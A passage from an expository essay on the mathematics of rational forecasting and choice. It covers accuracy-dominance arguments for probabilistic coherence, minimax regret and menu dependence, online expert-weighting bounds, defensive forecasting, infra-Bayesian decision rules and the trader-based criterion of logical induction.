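For the Brier score this is (*x* − *y*)², which also appeared in the proof that the score is proper. For other rules it is an asymmetric kind of distance called a Bregman divergence, but the argument about short steps from *q* toward *w* still works. Hess and Levine (2024) state in *How to Quantify the Coherence of a Set of Beliefs* that the gain in every world is therefore at least the divergence between the original list and the nearest coherent one.

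Predd and colleagues left open whether the theorem holds for discontinuous scoring rules. *Proper Scoring Rules and Domination* (Pruss, 2021) extended it to rules that don't simply add up the scores for separate events.

Requiring a strictly proper rule may seem to assume the conclusion, since under such a rule anyone who holds a coherent list of probabilities expects it to score better than any other list. Joyce later defended something close to this requirement. He argued that any coherent list could be the objective chances, and that someone who learned the chances should adopt them, so no acceptable measure of accuracy should let another list dominate a coherent one. Hájek replied that some claims, such as claims about the chances themselves, may not have chances. A simpler reason for a grader of forecasts to use a proper rule is that other rules reward people for misreporting what they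 believe.

### How much the guarantee is worth

The guarantee covers only the total score over the related questions, not the score on each one. If A happens, the forecast for A improves from a score of 0.49 to 0.444, but the forecast for B worsens from 0.16 to 0.188 and the one for "A or B" from 0.04 to 0.054. In each of the other two worlds, one forecast also improves and two worsen. No repair can avoid this, because any change to the forecast for an uncertain event makes that forecast worse either if the event happens or if it doesn't. Someone who cares only about whether A happens therefore has no guarantee that the coherent list will give them a better forecast.

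The gain is also usually small because it is a squared distance, so halving every error in the prices cuts the gain to a quarter. In the example, the gain is 0.0033, while luck alone changes the forecaster's total by at least 0.2 from one world to another. The informed forecaster in the cardinals example had a hundred forecasts that added up to 0.975. The nearest coherent list adds 0.00025 to each, which improves the total score by about 0.000006.

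Even without that repair, the informed forecaster scored better than the coherent one who gave every cardinal 1 percent. The theorem shows that for any incoherent list, *some* coherent list is more accurate in every world, but a coherent forecaster can still be less accurate than an incoherent one.

Some ways of making a forecast coherent don't improve it in every world. The most natural repair in the A/B example is to lower "A or B" to 0.7 and leave the other two probabilities alone. This reduces the error from 0.89 to 0.74 if neither candidate wins, but increases it by 0.05 if either does. If 0.3 and 0.4 were the right probabilities for A and B, this repair would still be better on average than moving to the nearest coherent list, with an expected gain of 0.01, three times as large. A forecaster who knows which probability is wrong should therefore correct that one, even though the ​correction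 isn't guaranteed to reduce the error in every world.

### Different scores, different repairs

The nearest coherent list depends on the scoring rule. The logarithmic score, another strictly proper rule, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened. Under this rule, the nearest coherent list in the A/B example is about 0.334, 0.439 and 0.773. If neither A nor B happens, this list has a Brier score of 0.902, worse than the original prices' 0.89. If B happens, the list nearest under the Brier score has a logarithmic score of 1.507, worse than the original prices' 1.496.

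The philosopher Aaron Bronfman suggested that it might be reasonable to keep incoherent forecasts if several rules are legitimate measures of accuracy and each leads to a different replacement. The A/B prices are an example. Every coherent list that beats them in all three worlds on the Brier score does worse than they do on the logarithmic score if B happens.

The forecaster can still improve slightly on both scores at once. The list 0.31, 0.411, 0.79 beats the original in every world on both scores, but it is also incoherent. A series of such improvements cannot end in a coherent list, because that list would then beat the original in every world on both scores, which no coherent list does.

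One reply follows Joyce, who allows that accuracy may be a vague notion and counts a claim about it as true if it holds on every reasonable way of making the notion precise. On every strictly proper and continuous scoring rule, some coherent list dominates the forecaster's prices, so those prices are less accurate than they need to be whichever rule is right. This is a good reason to call the prices defective, but it doesn't determine which prices should replace them. That difficulty disappears in a tournament that has announced its scoring rule.

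### Accuracy and other virtues

Joyce calls accuracy "only one virtue among many", alongside being informative, simple and well justified. If one of the other virtues is worth more than a tiny gain in accuracy, a person might reasonably keep a dominated list. Some defenders of the argument reply that accuracy is the only basic good a belief can have, and that the other virtues matter because they promote accuracy.

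The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011) reports Graham Oddie's counterexample about the flag of Suriname, which has one star. One person is certain that it has two, and another is split evenly between two and three. The first seems closer to the truth, yet has the worse total Brier score on the questions "one?", "two?" and "three?", 2 against 1.5. Joyce had already answered a similar objection about Kepler and Copernicus, who were both wrong about the earth's orbit, by pointing out that Kepler's other beliefs were more accurate. The same answer works for the flag if the questions are "at least two?" and "at least three?", because the person who is certain of two then scores 1 and the other scores 1.25. The total score can therefore reflect closeness to the truth, but only if the questions include ones on which the closer person does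 better.

Predd and colleagues allow a different scoring rule for each event, so a grader can give more weight to important questions. But Ben Levinstein points out that a question's importance can depend on how things turn out. For example, facts about a stranger's well-being matter far more to you in the worlds where you fall in love with that stranger. If the weights vary from world to world in this way, the score is no longer proper and the argument fails.

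### When the evidence favors the dominated list

Kenny Easwaran and Branden Fitelson argue that evidence can conflict with dominance. Suppose you know that a trick coin has a 0.7 chance of landing heads, and you give heads 0.7 and tails 0.6. Your forecasts are incoherent, but every pair that dominates them on the Brier score changes the forecast for heads, which is the one your evidence supports. If heads stays at 0.7, only the forecast for tails can change, and any change makes it less accurate in one of the two worlds.

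The case is less troubling than it looks, because evidence about heads is also evidence about tails. The sensible repair is to forecast 0.7 for heads and 0.3 for tails. This doesn't dominate the original forecasts, since it does worse if the coin lands tails, but it has a better expected total at the known chances, 0.42 against 0.51. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a theorem for such cases. If a person's forecasts fail to defer to the chances in the right way, some other list of forecasts has a better expected score according to every chance function the evidence leaves open. The theorem holds for any strictly proper and continuous scoring rule, provided each possible chance function is certain to be the right one by its own probabilities.

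Richard Pettigrew and others hope to use arguments like this one to derive all the rules of evidence from accuracy. Meacham doubts that they can, partly because the separate arguments rely on principles of choice that may be incompatible. In *Accuracy and Evidence* (2013), Pettigrew also considers treating fit with the evidence as a goal in its own right, for instance as a constraint on which forecasts a person may choose. If the constraint is that heads must stay at 0.7, no permitted list dominates the original, so the case against the original requires an argument other than dominance.

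### When the outcome is not on the list

The argument also assumes that a forecast doesn't affect the outcome. The Encyclopedia describes a mind reader who controls whether X happens. If you give X 0.8 and its negation 0.1, the mind reader makes X happen, and your total Brier score is 0.05, where lower is better. If you give any other numbers, the mind reader makes X false when you give X more than 0.5 and true otherwise, so no coherent forecast can score better than 0.5. A coherent list still dominates 0.8 and 0.1 if the outcome is held fixed, but if you adopted it, the mind reader would make X false.

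Bad records are a more ordinary problem. The proof shows that the nearest coherent list is closer to every corner than the original prices are, so the forecaster is guaranteed a better score only if the recorded outcomes form one of those corners. Suppose the organizers of a tournament resolve "A or B" as yes on election night, using early projections. A late upset then gives the post to someone else, and they resolve both A and B as no. Against this impossible record, the forecaster's original prices score 0.29 and the coherent list scores 0.353, which is worse by 0.063, or 19 times the guaranteed gain. If more than one record in twenty had this fault, moving to the coherent list would worsen the forecaster's scores on average.

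Kotawala (2026), in *Locally Coherent, Globally Incoherent*, derives this reversal in general and reports a possible example. Moving language models' forecasts to the nearest coherent list clearly improved their Brier scores on questions related by negation, by "and", or by the requirement that exactly one of several events happen. On "or" questions, the gain was only 0.0027, with a p-value of 0.07. Kotawala attributes the small gain to a small share of questions whose recorded answers contradicted the answers to their parts.

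A tester can use the theorem to check such an explanation case by case. If the records are consistent, the move cannot worsen the total Brier score of any group of related questions. If a group's score does get worse, either someone has recorded an outcome wrongly or the tester has left a possible world off the list.

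## Worst-case regret and choices judged world by world

An act, like a forecast, turns out better in some possible worlds than in others. Suppose a farmer must choose a crop without knowing whether the year will be wet or dry, and has no basis for giving either a probability. Crop X pays 4 either way, while crop Y pays 10 in a wet year and 1 in a dry one.

An act is dominated if some alternative does better in every possible world. In *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, Manski (2026) reports a consensus among decision theorists against choosing a dominated act, or one for which some alternative does better in some worlds and equally well in the rest. Neither crop dominates the other, so the farmer needs another rule to choose between them.

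Maximin picks the act whose worst payoff is highest. The worst payoff is 4 for X and 1 for Y, so maximin picks X. In 1951 the statistician Leonard Savage described a different rule, minimax regret. Regret is how much more an alternative would have earned than the chosen act in a given world. An act's worst-case regret is its largest regret across all possible worlds and available alternatives. A farmer who plants X misses out on 6 in a wet year, while one who plants Y misses out on 3 in a dry one. Minimax regret picks the act with the smallest worst-case regret, which is Y.

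A farmer who can divide the land can do even better by this standard. Planting two-thirds of it with Y and one-third with X pays 8 in a wet year and 2 in a dry one, in each case 2 less than the best crop for that year. A farmer following maximin would still plant only X. Manski gives the general formula for a health planner who can divide patients between two treatments, and argues that dividing them limits the damage whichever treatment turns out to be worse.

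### When an unused option changes the choice

Now a third crop, W, comes on the market. It pays nothing in a wet year and 12 in a dry one.

| Crop | Wet year | Dry year | Worst payoff | Worst-case regret without W | Worst-case regret with W |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 4 | 4 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| Y | 10 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 11 |
| W | 0 | 12 | 0 | – | 10 |

If the farmer has to plant a single crop, minimax regret now picks X, even though in two-way comparisons it ranks W above Y, W above X and Y above X. Adding W to the options makes the farmer switch from Y to X, although the farmer doesn't plant W. Maximin never behaves like this, because an act's worst payoff does not depend on what else is available.

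The statistician Herman Chernoff pointed this out in 1954 and considered it a very serious fault. *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (Anderson and Zachary, 2022) shows how easily someone could exploit it. If an option is strictly the best in at least one scenario, adding a single decoy can make that option the minimax-regret choice. The decoy beats the option in that scenario and does terribly in all the others. W is a decoy of this kind for X. Britain's National Grid has used minimax regret to decide each year which network projects to start. Wherever firms supply the options, one of the firms could submit a decoy.

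A longer menu is sometimes a good reason to change one's choice, because the added option can carry information about the others. A diner who learns that a restaurant also serves fresh lobster may order the fish instead of the steak, because the kitchen is probably good with seafood. A participant in the online discussion *Must humans obey the Axiom of Irrelevant Alternatives?* could think of no reasonable case of menu dependence once such information is excluded. The farmer learns nothing about the weather or the other crops from W, so this reason for changing a choice doesn't apply.

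Manski offers a different defense in *Econometrics For Decision Making* (2019). He argues that menu dependence matters only if it makes people worse off, and that a unique minimax-regret choice is never dominated. If an alternative did at least as well in every world, its regret would be no larger in any world, so it would also minimize maximum regret and the choice would not be unique.

This defense is limited because Manski's guarantee covers only the options the farmer lists. Neither Y nor W dominates X, but planting half the land with Y and half with W pays 5 in a wet year and 6.5 in a dry one, which is more than X pays in either. X is therefore never the best crop on average, whatever the probability of a wet year. If the options include dividing the land, minimax regret no longer selects X and instead selects about 48 percent Y and 52 percent W.

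The farmer also cannot keep regret and remove the menu dependence. Anderson and Zachary prove that, with three or more options, any rule that minimizes a continuous, nondecreasing function of the regrets must either be menu-dependent or amount to minimizing expected cost under some set of probabilities. Minimax regret does satisfy a weaker condition, which *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) uses as an axiom: new options that are never strictly the best in any world cannot change the choice among the old ones. W is the best crop in a dry year, and because regret measures shortfall from the best achievable result, adding W increases the regret of every other crop in that year. Menu dependence is tolerable when the menu holds everything the farmer could do, but not when someone with a stake in the decision writes the menu.

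### How regret differs from a Dutch book

Let *u*(*c*, *w*) be the payoff of act *c* in world *w*. The regret of *c* relative to an alternative *d* in world *w* is *u*(*d*, *w*) − *u*(*c*, *w*).

- The largest improvement that some alternative guarantees is the maximum over *d* of the **minimum** over *w* of this regret. It is positive exactly when *c* is dominated (given finitely many acts and worlds).
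- Worst-case regret is the maximum over *d* of the **maximum** over *w*.

In a Dutch book, refusing the bettor's bets (*d*) dominates accepting them (*c*). The forecaster's regret for accepting rather than refusing equals the bettor's profit, which is positive in every world. Incoherence therefore means that the same alternative yields positive regret in every world. Worst-case regret instead compares a choice with the best alternative in the single world where that regret is largest.

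A forecast of 0.5 on one event is coherent, so no other forecast dominates it, but its worst-case regret is 0.25. The forecaster scores 0.25 in either world, and the right answer, 1 or 0, would have scored 0. In the A/B example, the forecaster's three incoherent prices have a guaranteed improvement of 0.0033 and a worst-case regret of 0.89, which occurs if neither candidate wins. Only the 0.0033 comes from a mistake that the forecaster could have corrected before the election.

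The same contrast exists when someone knows only that the probabilities lie in a certain set. *Regret-based budgeted decision rules under severe uncertainty* (2024) defines the regret of keeping one act instead of another as the largest expected gain from switching, under any probabilities in that set. A sure loss corresponds to the case where the smallest expected gain is positive, so switching is an improvement under all the probabilities in the set.

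Minimizing worst-case regret is a bad way to choose a single forecast. In each world, a forecast of 1 for every true statement and 0 for every false one has a Brier score of zero, so regret equals the Brier score, and minimizing its worst case gives 0.5 for any single uncertain event. If A and B can't both happen, the forecasts for A, B and "A or B" are 1/3, 1/3 and 2/3, regardless of polling data. Regret becomes useful for forecasting when the forecaster is compared with a limited set of rivals and has many rounds to learn which of them is good.

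### Guarantees for every sequence of outcomes

In online learning, a learner makes a decision in each of *T* rounds and sees the result before the next. A possible world is now a whole sequence of outcomes. The learner gets advice from *N* experts, which may be people, models or fixed rules. Each expert has a loss between 0 and 1 in every round. Regret is the learner's total loss minus the lowest total loss of any expert.

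The weighted-experts algorithm starts by giving every expert the same weight. After each round, the learner multiplies each expert's weight by *e* to the power −*η* × (that expert's loss in the round), where the learning rate *η* is a small positive number. The learner then follows the experts in proportion to their weights. If the experts give forecasts judged by the Brier score, the learner can do this by announcing the weighted average of the forecasts, which scores no worse than the weighted average of the experts' scores.

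The total weight *W* limits how far behind the learner can fall:

1. *W* starts at *N*. At the end it is at least the best expert's own weight, *e* to the power −*η* × (best expert's total loss).
2. In each round, the natural logarithm of *W* changes by at most −*η* × (learner's loss) + *η*²/8. This follows from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits such averages when losses lie between 0 and 1.
3. Adding up the rounds and comparing the start with the end gives

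learner's total loss − best expert's total loss ≤ (ln *N*)/*η* + *ηT*/8.

A high learning rate makes the learner overreact to luck, while a low one makes it slow to abandon bad experts. The best compromise is *η* = √(8 ln *N* / *T*), which gives a regret bound of √((*T*/2) ln *N*). The result comes from a 2006 textbook by Nicolò Cesa-Bianchi and Gábor Lugosi, and *Improved learning rates in multi-unit uniform price auctions* (2025) restates it. For 1,000 rounds and 10 experts, the learning rate is 0.136, so an expert who has lost 10 more than the leader has about a quarter of the leader's weight. The regret is at most about 34, or 0.034 a round.

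A learner who doesn't know *T* in advance can lower the rate as the rounds go by. *On Theorem 2.3 in "Prediction, Learning, and Games" by Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi* (2010) proves a bound of √(*T* ln *N*) for this version, which is about 48 in the example.

Nothing in the proof assumes that the past resembles the future. The bound holds even if an adversary picks the losses. (Logical inductors, which the next section covers, have a related guarantee, with trading strategies in place of experts.)

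A regret bound guarantees much less than good performance. If all ten experts predict badly, the learner may too. Adding experts helps only up to a point. If the outcomes are yes or no, the loss is the absolute error, and the learner includes an expert for every possible sequence of answers, one of these 2*ᵀ* experts is sure to be perfect. But the bound on the learner's loss becomes 0.59 a round, while a learner who always says 0.5 loses only 0.5 a round. Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2011), in *Dynamics of Inductive Inference in a Unified Framework*, similarly conclude that giving more weight to theories that would have minimized past regret does not produce effective predictions without some further knowledge of the problem.

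The comparison is also with a single fixed expert. If one expert is excellent in the first half and another in the second, following either one throughout may give poor results. *Efficient Tracking of Large Classes of Experts* (2011) gives regret bounds against rivals that may switch experts *C* times. Apart from logarithmic factors, these bounds grow with the square root of *C* + 1, so allowing eight switches instead of none roughly triples the bound.

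Another weakness is that regret changes only the learner's decisions and holds the outcomes fixed. Suppose a learner deals repeatedly with a partner who cooperates only with people who cooperated last time. Given any fixed record of the partner's behavior, cheating every time would have earned more, so a learner with low regret drifts toward cheating. But if the learner had always cooperated, the partner would have cooperated more often and the learner would have earned more than it did by cheating.

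### Forecasting by correcting past errors

Vladimir Vovk and Glenn Shafer based a theory of probability on betting games. In each round, Forecaster announces a price for an event, Skeptic bets at that price, then the outcome follows. A law of probability becomes the claim that Skeptic has a strategy that never risks bankruptcy and makes Skeptic very rich if the law fails. For example, if it rains on half of the days for which Forecaster said 0.3, Skeptic could have grown rich by betting on rain on those days.

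Vovk, Takemura and Shafer (2005), in *Defensive forecasting*, turned this into a method for making forecasts. Forecaster finds out how Skeptic would bet at each price and announces a price at which Skeptic cannot gain. Such a price always exists if Skeptic's stake changes continuously with the price:

- If Skeptic would buy (or not bet) even at a price of 1, Forecaster announces 1, and the ticket cannot pay more than it cost.
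- If Skeptic would sell (or not bet) even at 0, Forecaster announces 0, and Skeptic receives nothing for a ticket that might pay out.
- Otherwise Skeptic buys at 0 and sells at 1, so the stake passes through zero at some price in between. Forecaster announces that price, and Skeptic bets nothing.

Skeptic's capital therefore never grows, whatever happens. *Competitive on-line learning with a convex loss function* states that, as a result, for any law Skeptic can enforce with a continuous strategy, some forecasting method satisfies the law perfectly. A designer who wants forecasts with a certain property writes down bets that would make money if the forecasts lacked it, then chooses forecasts that prevent those bets from making money.

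*In Defense of Defensive Forecasting* (Perdomo and Recht, 2025) starts with the simplest target, an average forecast that matches the overall frequency of the event. The forecaster announces 1 if the number of times the event has happened exceeds the sum of the forecasts so far, and 0 otherwise. This amounts to repeating the last outcome, and after *T* rounds the average forecast is within 1/*T* of the frequency. But if rainy and dry days alternate, starting with rain, the forecasts are wrong every day and have the worst possible Brier score, 1, even though their average is exactly right after any even number of days.

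Forecasts that meet harder targets are more useful. Perdomo and Recht derive versions of the method that have low regret against any constant action, or against the best linear combination of known facts about each case. Other versions achieve a smoothed form of calibration, in which nearby forecasts are assessed together. Vovk's *Defensive forecasting for optimal prediction with expert advice* (2007) extends the method to experts whose advice depends on the learner's own forecast.

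A defensive forecast alone doesn't guarantee exact calibration, because the bets that enforce calibration can jump as the price changes. No forecaster whose next forecast can be predicted stays calibrated in a world where it rains whenever that forecast is below 0.5 and is dry otherwise. Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra solved this by randomizing the forecast. In Perdomo and Recht's version, Forecaster computes a defensive forecast and then randomly rounds it to one of the two nearest points on a grid.

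A forecaster can therefore be well calibrated over a long record without knowing what causes the events. Perdomo and Recht say that the forecasts are only as good as the baseline they are compared with, and that nobody can guarantee in advance that the baseline will fit. A method like this also needs outcomes as it goes along, so it cannot correct its forecasts when every question resolves in the 2030s.

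### The worst case over a set of probabilities

A Bayesian learner starts with a list of hypotheses, gives each a probability, and updates those probabilities as evidence arrives. The usual guarantees assume that the truth is on the list. This assumption is unrealistic for a learner that is part of the world it studies, since it cannot hold a complete model of something more complex than itself.

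Infra-Bayesianism, which Diffractor and Vanessa Kosoy introduced in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* (2020), replaces complete hypotheses with partial ones. Each hypothesis is a convex set of probability distributions. An act's value under a hypothesis is its lowest expected payoff over the set, and the agent picks the act with the highest value. This rule is ordinary expected-value maximization when the set contains only one distribution, and maximin when it contains every distribution. If the farmer knows that the probability of a wet year is between 0.4 and 0.7, crop Y's lowest expected payoff is 4.6, which beats X. If the range is 0.2 to 0.9, Y's lowest expected payoff falls to 2.8, and X is better.

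When the agent receives evidence, the infra-Bayesian update attaches to each distribution in the set the payoff that the agent's plan would have earned in the cases the evidence has ruled out. This keeps the agent's later choices in line with its original plan. If the agent only updated each distribution, a plan that looked best beforehand could look wrong halfway through, even though the agent had foreseen the evidence.

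In one thought experiment from this literature, a quizmaster has two yes-or-no questions, each equally likely to have either answer, and asks the player one of them. The player wins 1.1 for a right answer and loses 1 for a wrong one. A Bayesian who treats the choice of question as unrelated to the answers expects to gain 0.05. But the quizmaster can predict both the truth and the player's answers, and picks a question the player will get wrong whenever there is one. The player is right on both questions only a quarter of the time, and so loses 0.475 on average. An infra-Bayesian who allows for every way of picking the question declines to play. The thought experiment's inventors call this a Dutch book, though the term usually means a guaranteed loss and this player sometimes wins. Armendt's version of the Dutch book argument excludes bettors with inside knowledge, such as this quizmaster.

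Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, prove guarantees for repeated decisions by comparing the agent's total reward with the highest worst-case expected reward achievable under a true hypothesis, instead of with the reward of the best action in hindsight. In some of these problems, regret against the best action in hindsight must grow exponentially with the length of each episode. Regret against their benchmark avoids this, and in two important classes of problem it grows with the square root of the number of rounds. An agent with low regret on all its hypotheses also does well in favorable environments, because it earns about as much as the true hypothesis with the highest guarantee allows it to secure. For one of the two classes, though, their algorithm is not computationally efficient.

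Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built a small working agent in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*. In their main test, the agent repeatedly chooses between two slot-machine arms, which pay 1 with probabilities 0.7 and 0.3. In a risky world, the better arm also has a small chance of losing 1,000. The agent does not assign a probability to whether the world is risky.

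| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Runs with a catastrophe | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian who expects 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian who expects 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian who expects 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

The infra-Bayesian agent beats only the Bayesian whose prior is badly wrong. When nearly every world is safe, its median regret is about a hundred times that of the well-informed Bayesian, equivalent to pulling the worse arm 99 times. The experiment measures how much extra regret comes from guarding against a bad prior, and whether that protection is worthwhile depends on how likely the prior is to be bad.

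### Excess caution and the list of worlds

Savage called maximin "ultrapessimistic" because it can ignore any amount of evidence. Suppose the standard treatment for a disease works half the time, and a trial tests a new one that could have any success rate. If a doctor would prescribe the new treatment after some possible trial result, that result could occur by luck even when the treatment's true success rate is 0.4. In that world, the doctor's patients do worse on average than under the standard treatment, so maximin sticks with the standard treatment whatever the trial shows. Minimax regret, by contrast, does respond to the evidence, and Manski explains that in trials that give each treatment to equally many patients, it usually comes close to choosing whichever did better.

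Maximin can also base the whole choice on one disastrous scenario. If every plan does terribly there, maximin selects the one that does least badly, even if the difference is small and that plan does much worse in other scenarios. Minimax regret largely avoids this problem too, because a scenario in which all plans do about equally badly produces little regret. Anderson and Zachary compared the rules on random costs between 0 and 1, with three options and two equally likely scenarios. Minimizing the worst cost gave an average cost of 0.343, and minimax regret gave 0.329. A planner who knew that the scenarios were equally likely could have achieved 0.325.

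Defenders of maximin have some replies. Puppe and Schlag (2006) found that the axioms John Milnor used to justify the rule are also consistent with a rule that ignores some worlds, if payoffs in those worlds are always lower than in all the others. Hargreaves Heap and Seven (2026) study games in which both players can gain. In some of these games, both players do better when both play maximin than in any Nash equilibrium, where each player's strategy is a best response to the other's. They argue that such games are not oddities because there are as many of them, in the sense used for infinite sets, as there are games in a comparison class. That is a weak sense of "not odd", since by the same measure there are as many numbers between 0 and 0.001 as between 0 and 1.

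Infra-Bayesians reply that they assume the worst only about what the agent cannot learn. The agent still has ordinary probabilities over its partial hypotheses, and one of these hypotheses can assign a very low probability to a stroke in the next minute. A hypothesis under which every act turns out equally badly adds the same amount to the value of each act, so it does not affect the comparison between them.

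The objection that minimax regret depends on which worlds are listed is harder to answer. Suppose the farmer, choosing between X and Y, adds a flood year in which X still pays 4 and Y loses 5. The worst-case regret of Y rises from 3 to 9, and minimax regret switches to X. This happens whether floods come every other year or once in ten thousand years. Anderson and Zachary prove that when a planner is choosing *n* continuous quantities, under fairly mild conditions, at most *n* + 1 scenarios determine the answer. For a single quantity, such as how much generating capacity to buy, at most two scenarios matter, and the planner could delete the rest without changing the answer. Someone who adopted the rule to avoid arbitrary probabilities may have chosen those two scenarios just as arbitrarily.

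Expected value also needs a list of worlds, and leaving a flood off that list harms a farmer who uses probabilities just as much. But probabilities let the farmer include a far-fetched world without basing the decision on it. Anderson and Zachary suggest a compromise, in which planners set limits on the probabilities of extreme scenarios and then guard against the worst case within those limits. This helps even if the farmer knows only that the probability of a flood is below one half, because the worst expected regret is then lower for Y than for X.

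## When the reasoner cannot tell which worlds are possible

A farmer who forgets about floods has left a possible world off the list. People doing mathematics often make the opposite mistake of keeping impossible worlds on the list, because nobody has yet done the calculations that would rule them out.

Suppose a forecaster has to price a ticket on "8,633 is a prime number" and has time to check only that 2, 3 and 5 don't divide it. About 41 percent of numbers this size that pass the check are prime, so the forecaster says 0.4. But 8,633 is 89 × 97, so it isn't prime in any logically possible world, and the only coherent price by de Finetti's standard is 0. Anyone who knows the factors can sell the forecaster a ticket for 0.4 and be certain of keeping the money.

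*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) credits this objection to the philosopher Ellery Eells, who noted in 1990 that a bettor needs only one logical fact the forecaster lacks to make a Dutch book. To be safe from every Dutch book, the forecaster would have to know every logical truth. Armendt's rule that the bettor may have no extra information about the world doesn't exclude this bettor, who has only done more arithmetic.

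The philosopher Ian Hacking called in 1967 for a weaker condition that people with limited time could meet, and Eells also called for one. One candidate is to treat a world as possible until someone proves that it isn't. This allows the price of 0.4, but it also allows 0.001 and 0.999, which look like much worse guesses for someone who has done so little checking. Garrabrant and colleagues wanted a condition that a computer program can meet and that still separates good guesses from bad ones.

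### A market in mathematical sentences

In their framework, every sentence of a formal language has a ticket that pays if the sentence is true. Every day, a reasoner posts a price for each ticket and has to buy or sell at that price.

Meanwhile, a program called a deductive process proves theorems. Each day it adds sentences to a finite list, and it never removes any. In the standard example, the list for day *n* contains every theorem of Peano arithmetic (the usual axioms for whole numbers) that has a proof of at most *n* characters.

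A world assigns "true" or "false" to every sentence. It is open on day *n* if it obeys the rules for "and", "or" and "not" and makes everything on that day's list true. It doesn't have to make mathematical sense in any other way. On an early day there are open worlds in which 8,633 is prime and also equals 89 × 97, because neither sentence is built from the other with "and", "or" and "not". These worlds close once the process proves that 8,633 is not prime. For any finite set of sentences, a program can use a truth table to find which combinations of true and false are still open.

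The bettors, called traders, are programs too. A trader takes all the prices so far, including today's, and computes how many tickets to buy or sell. It has to compute its orders for day *n* in polynomial time, which means the number of steps can grow no faster than some fixed power of *n*. Every trader can therefore run for longer each day, but none can run a calculation whose length doubles daily.

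### What counts as exploiting the reasoner

In the notation of the Dutch book proof, let *bᵢ* be the trader's stakes on day *i* and *pᵢ* the prices. By day *n*, the trader's cash and tickets are together worth

*b*₁·(*w* − *p*₁) + *b*₂·(*w* − *p*₂) + … + *bₙ*·(*w* − *pₙ*)

in world *w*. Work out this number for every day *n* and every world that is open on that day. The trader exploits the reasoner if the resulting set of numbers is bounded below but not above. In other words, there is a limit to how far behind the trader can ever be in an open world, and no limit to how far ahead. A logical inductor is a reasoner whose prices no polynomial-time trader exploits.

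A Dutch book needs only one gain, as long as it occurs in every world. Exploitation requires an unlimited gain, but that gain does not have to occur in every open world. Selling one ticket on "8,633 is prime" for 0.4 does not exploit anyone, because the profit cannot exceed 0.4.

If tickets were valued by what is actually true, a reasoner could never check its own position, because no program can work out the truth of every sentence of arithmetic. The axioms also leave some sentences undecided. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, 2024) explains that paying only for proofs would not solve the problem, because the prices would then be forecasts of what mathematicians can prove. An undecidable sentence and its negation would both be worth 0, although one of them must be true.

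With open worlds, a trader can profit from tickets that never pay. Suppose the axioms prove "S or T" but don't prove either S or T on its own. A trader buys 10 tickets on S at 0.20 and 10 on T at 0.30, for 5 in total. Once "S or T" is on the list, at least one of the two is true in every open world, so the tickets are worth at least 10. The trader is at least 5 ahead and can repeat the purchase without limit if the prices don't change.

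### Two traders at work

Suppose a trader buys a ticket each day, for 0.50, on a new sentence that the deductive process will prove ten days later. On any given day, there may be open worlds in which all the trader's unproved sentences are false.

| Day | Tickets on proved sentences | Tickets on unproved sentences | Worth in the worst open world | Worth in the best open world |
|---|---|---|---|---|
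| 1 | 0 | 1 | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| 10 | 0 | 10 | −5 | +5 |
| 20 | 10 | 10 | 0 | +10 |
| 100 | 90 | 10 | +40 | +50 |

The trader's net loss never exceeds 5 and its gains have no limit, so it exploits the reasoner. A logical inductor cannot keep selling such tickets at 0.50.

If each proof took longer than the last, a trader that bought every day would accumulate unproved tickets, and its possible loss would grow without limit. A more careful trader buys one ticket and waits for the proof before buying another. It may wait for centuries between purchases, but it never has more than 0.50 at risk and gains 0.50 each time. The reasoner can stop these gains only by raising the price of later sentences in the series toward 1, long before their proofs arrive.

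A second trader compares the prices of a sentence S and its double negation, "not not S", without needing a proof or knowing what S is about. It buys the cheaper one and sells the more expensive one, and the number of tickets it trades of each equals the gap between the prices. If S costs 0.40 and "not not S" costs 0.60, the trader buys 0.2 of a ticket on S for 0.08 and sells 0.2 of a ticket on "not not S" for 0.12. The two sentences have the same truth value in every open world, so the payouts cancel and the trader keeps 0.04.

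If the gap lasts, the trader gains 0.04 a day forever. A trader can exploit even a gap that halves every day. The trade carries no risk, so the trader can multiply its order on day *n* by 4ⁿ, which exactly offsets its shrinking profit. The number 4ⁿ has only about 0.6*n* digits, so the trader can write it down in polynomial time.

### How to find prices that defeat every trader

Setting today's prices looks circular, because they have to allow for how traders will react to them. For the sentence "Today's price for this sentence is below 0.50", a trader that buys at any price below 0.50 and sells at any other price always wins. Garrabrant and colleagues exclude this trader by requiring orders to change continuously with prices. This guarantees a price at which a trader cannot gain, as in defensive forecasting.

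Their method prices many sentences at once using Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which implies that any continuous map from a cube of any dimension to itself leaves at least one point in place.

1. Start with any list of prices and see what the trader would order. Raise each price by the number of tickets it would buy, or lower it by the number it would sell, stopping at 1 and 0.
2. By Brouwer's theorem, this adjustment leaves some list unchanged. At those prices the trader either does nothing, buys at 1 or sells at 0, and so cannot profit in any world.
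3. The exact prices may be irrational. A program therefore tries lists of fractions until it finds one at which the trader gains at most 1/2ⁿ on day *n* in any world. Over all days, this comes to less than 1.

This handles only one trader, so the algorithm combines all polynomial-time traders into one. It lists them and brings in the *k*th on day *k*, in copies with budgets of 1, 2, 3 and so on. A copy with budget *b* scales down its orders so that its net loss can never exceed *b* in any open world, and its weight in the combination is 1/2^(*k*+*b*). With these weights, the combined net loss of all the copies cannot exceed 2.

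No trader can exploit the prices. If one could, one of its copies would win without limit. The combined trader receives a fixed fraction of that copy's winnings and loses at most 2 on the others, so it would also win without limit. But the prices keep the combined trader's total gain below 1.

### What follows from the criterion

Garrabrant and colleagues list 17 properties that people have wanted in a reasoner about mathematics. They designed their algorithm to have only two, computability and resistance to exploitation, and prove that ten others follow. Many of the proofs describe a trader that would get rich if the property failed. The main results include these:

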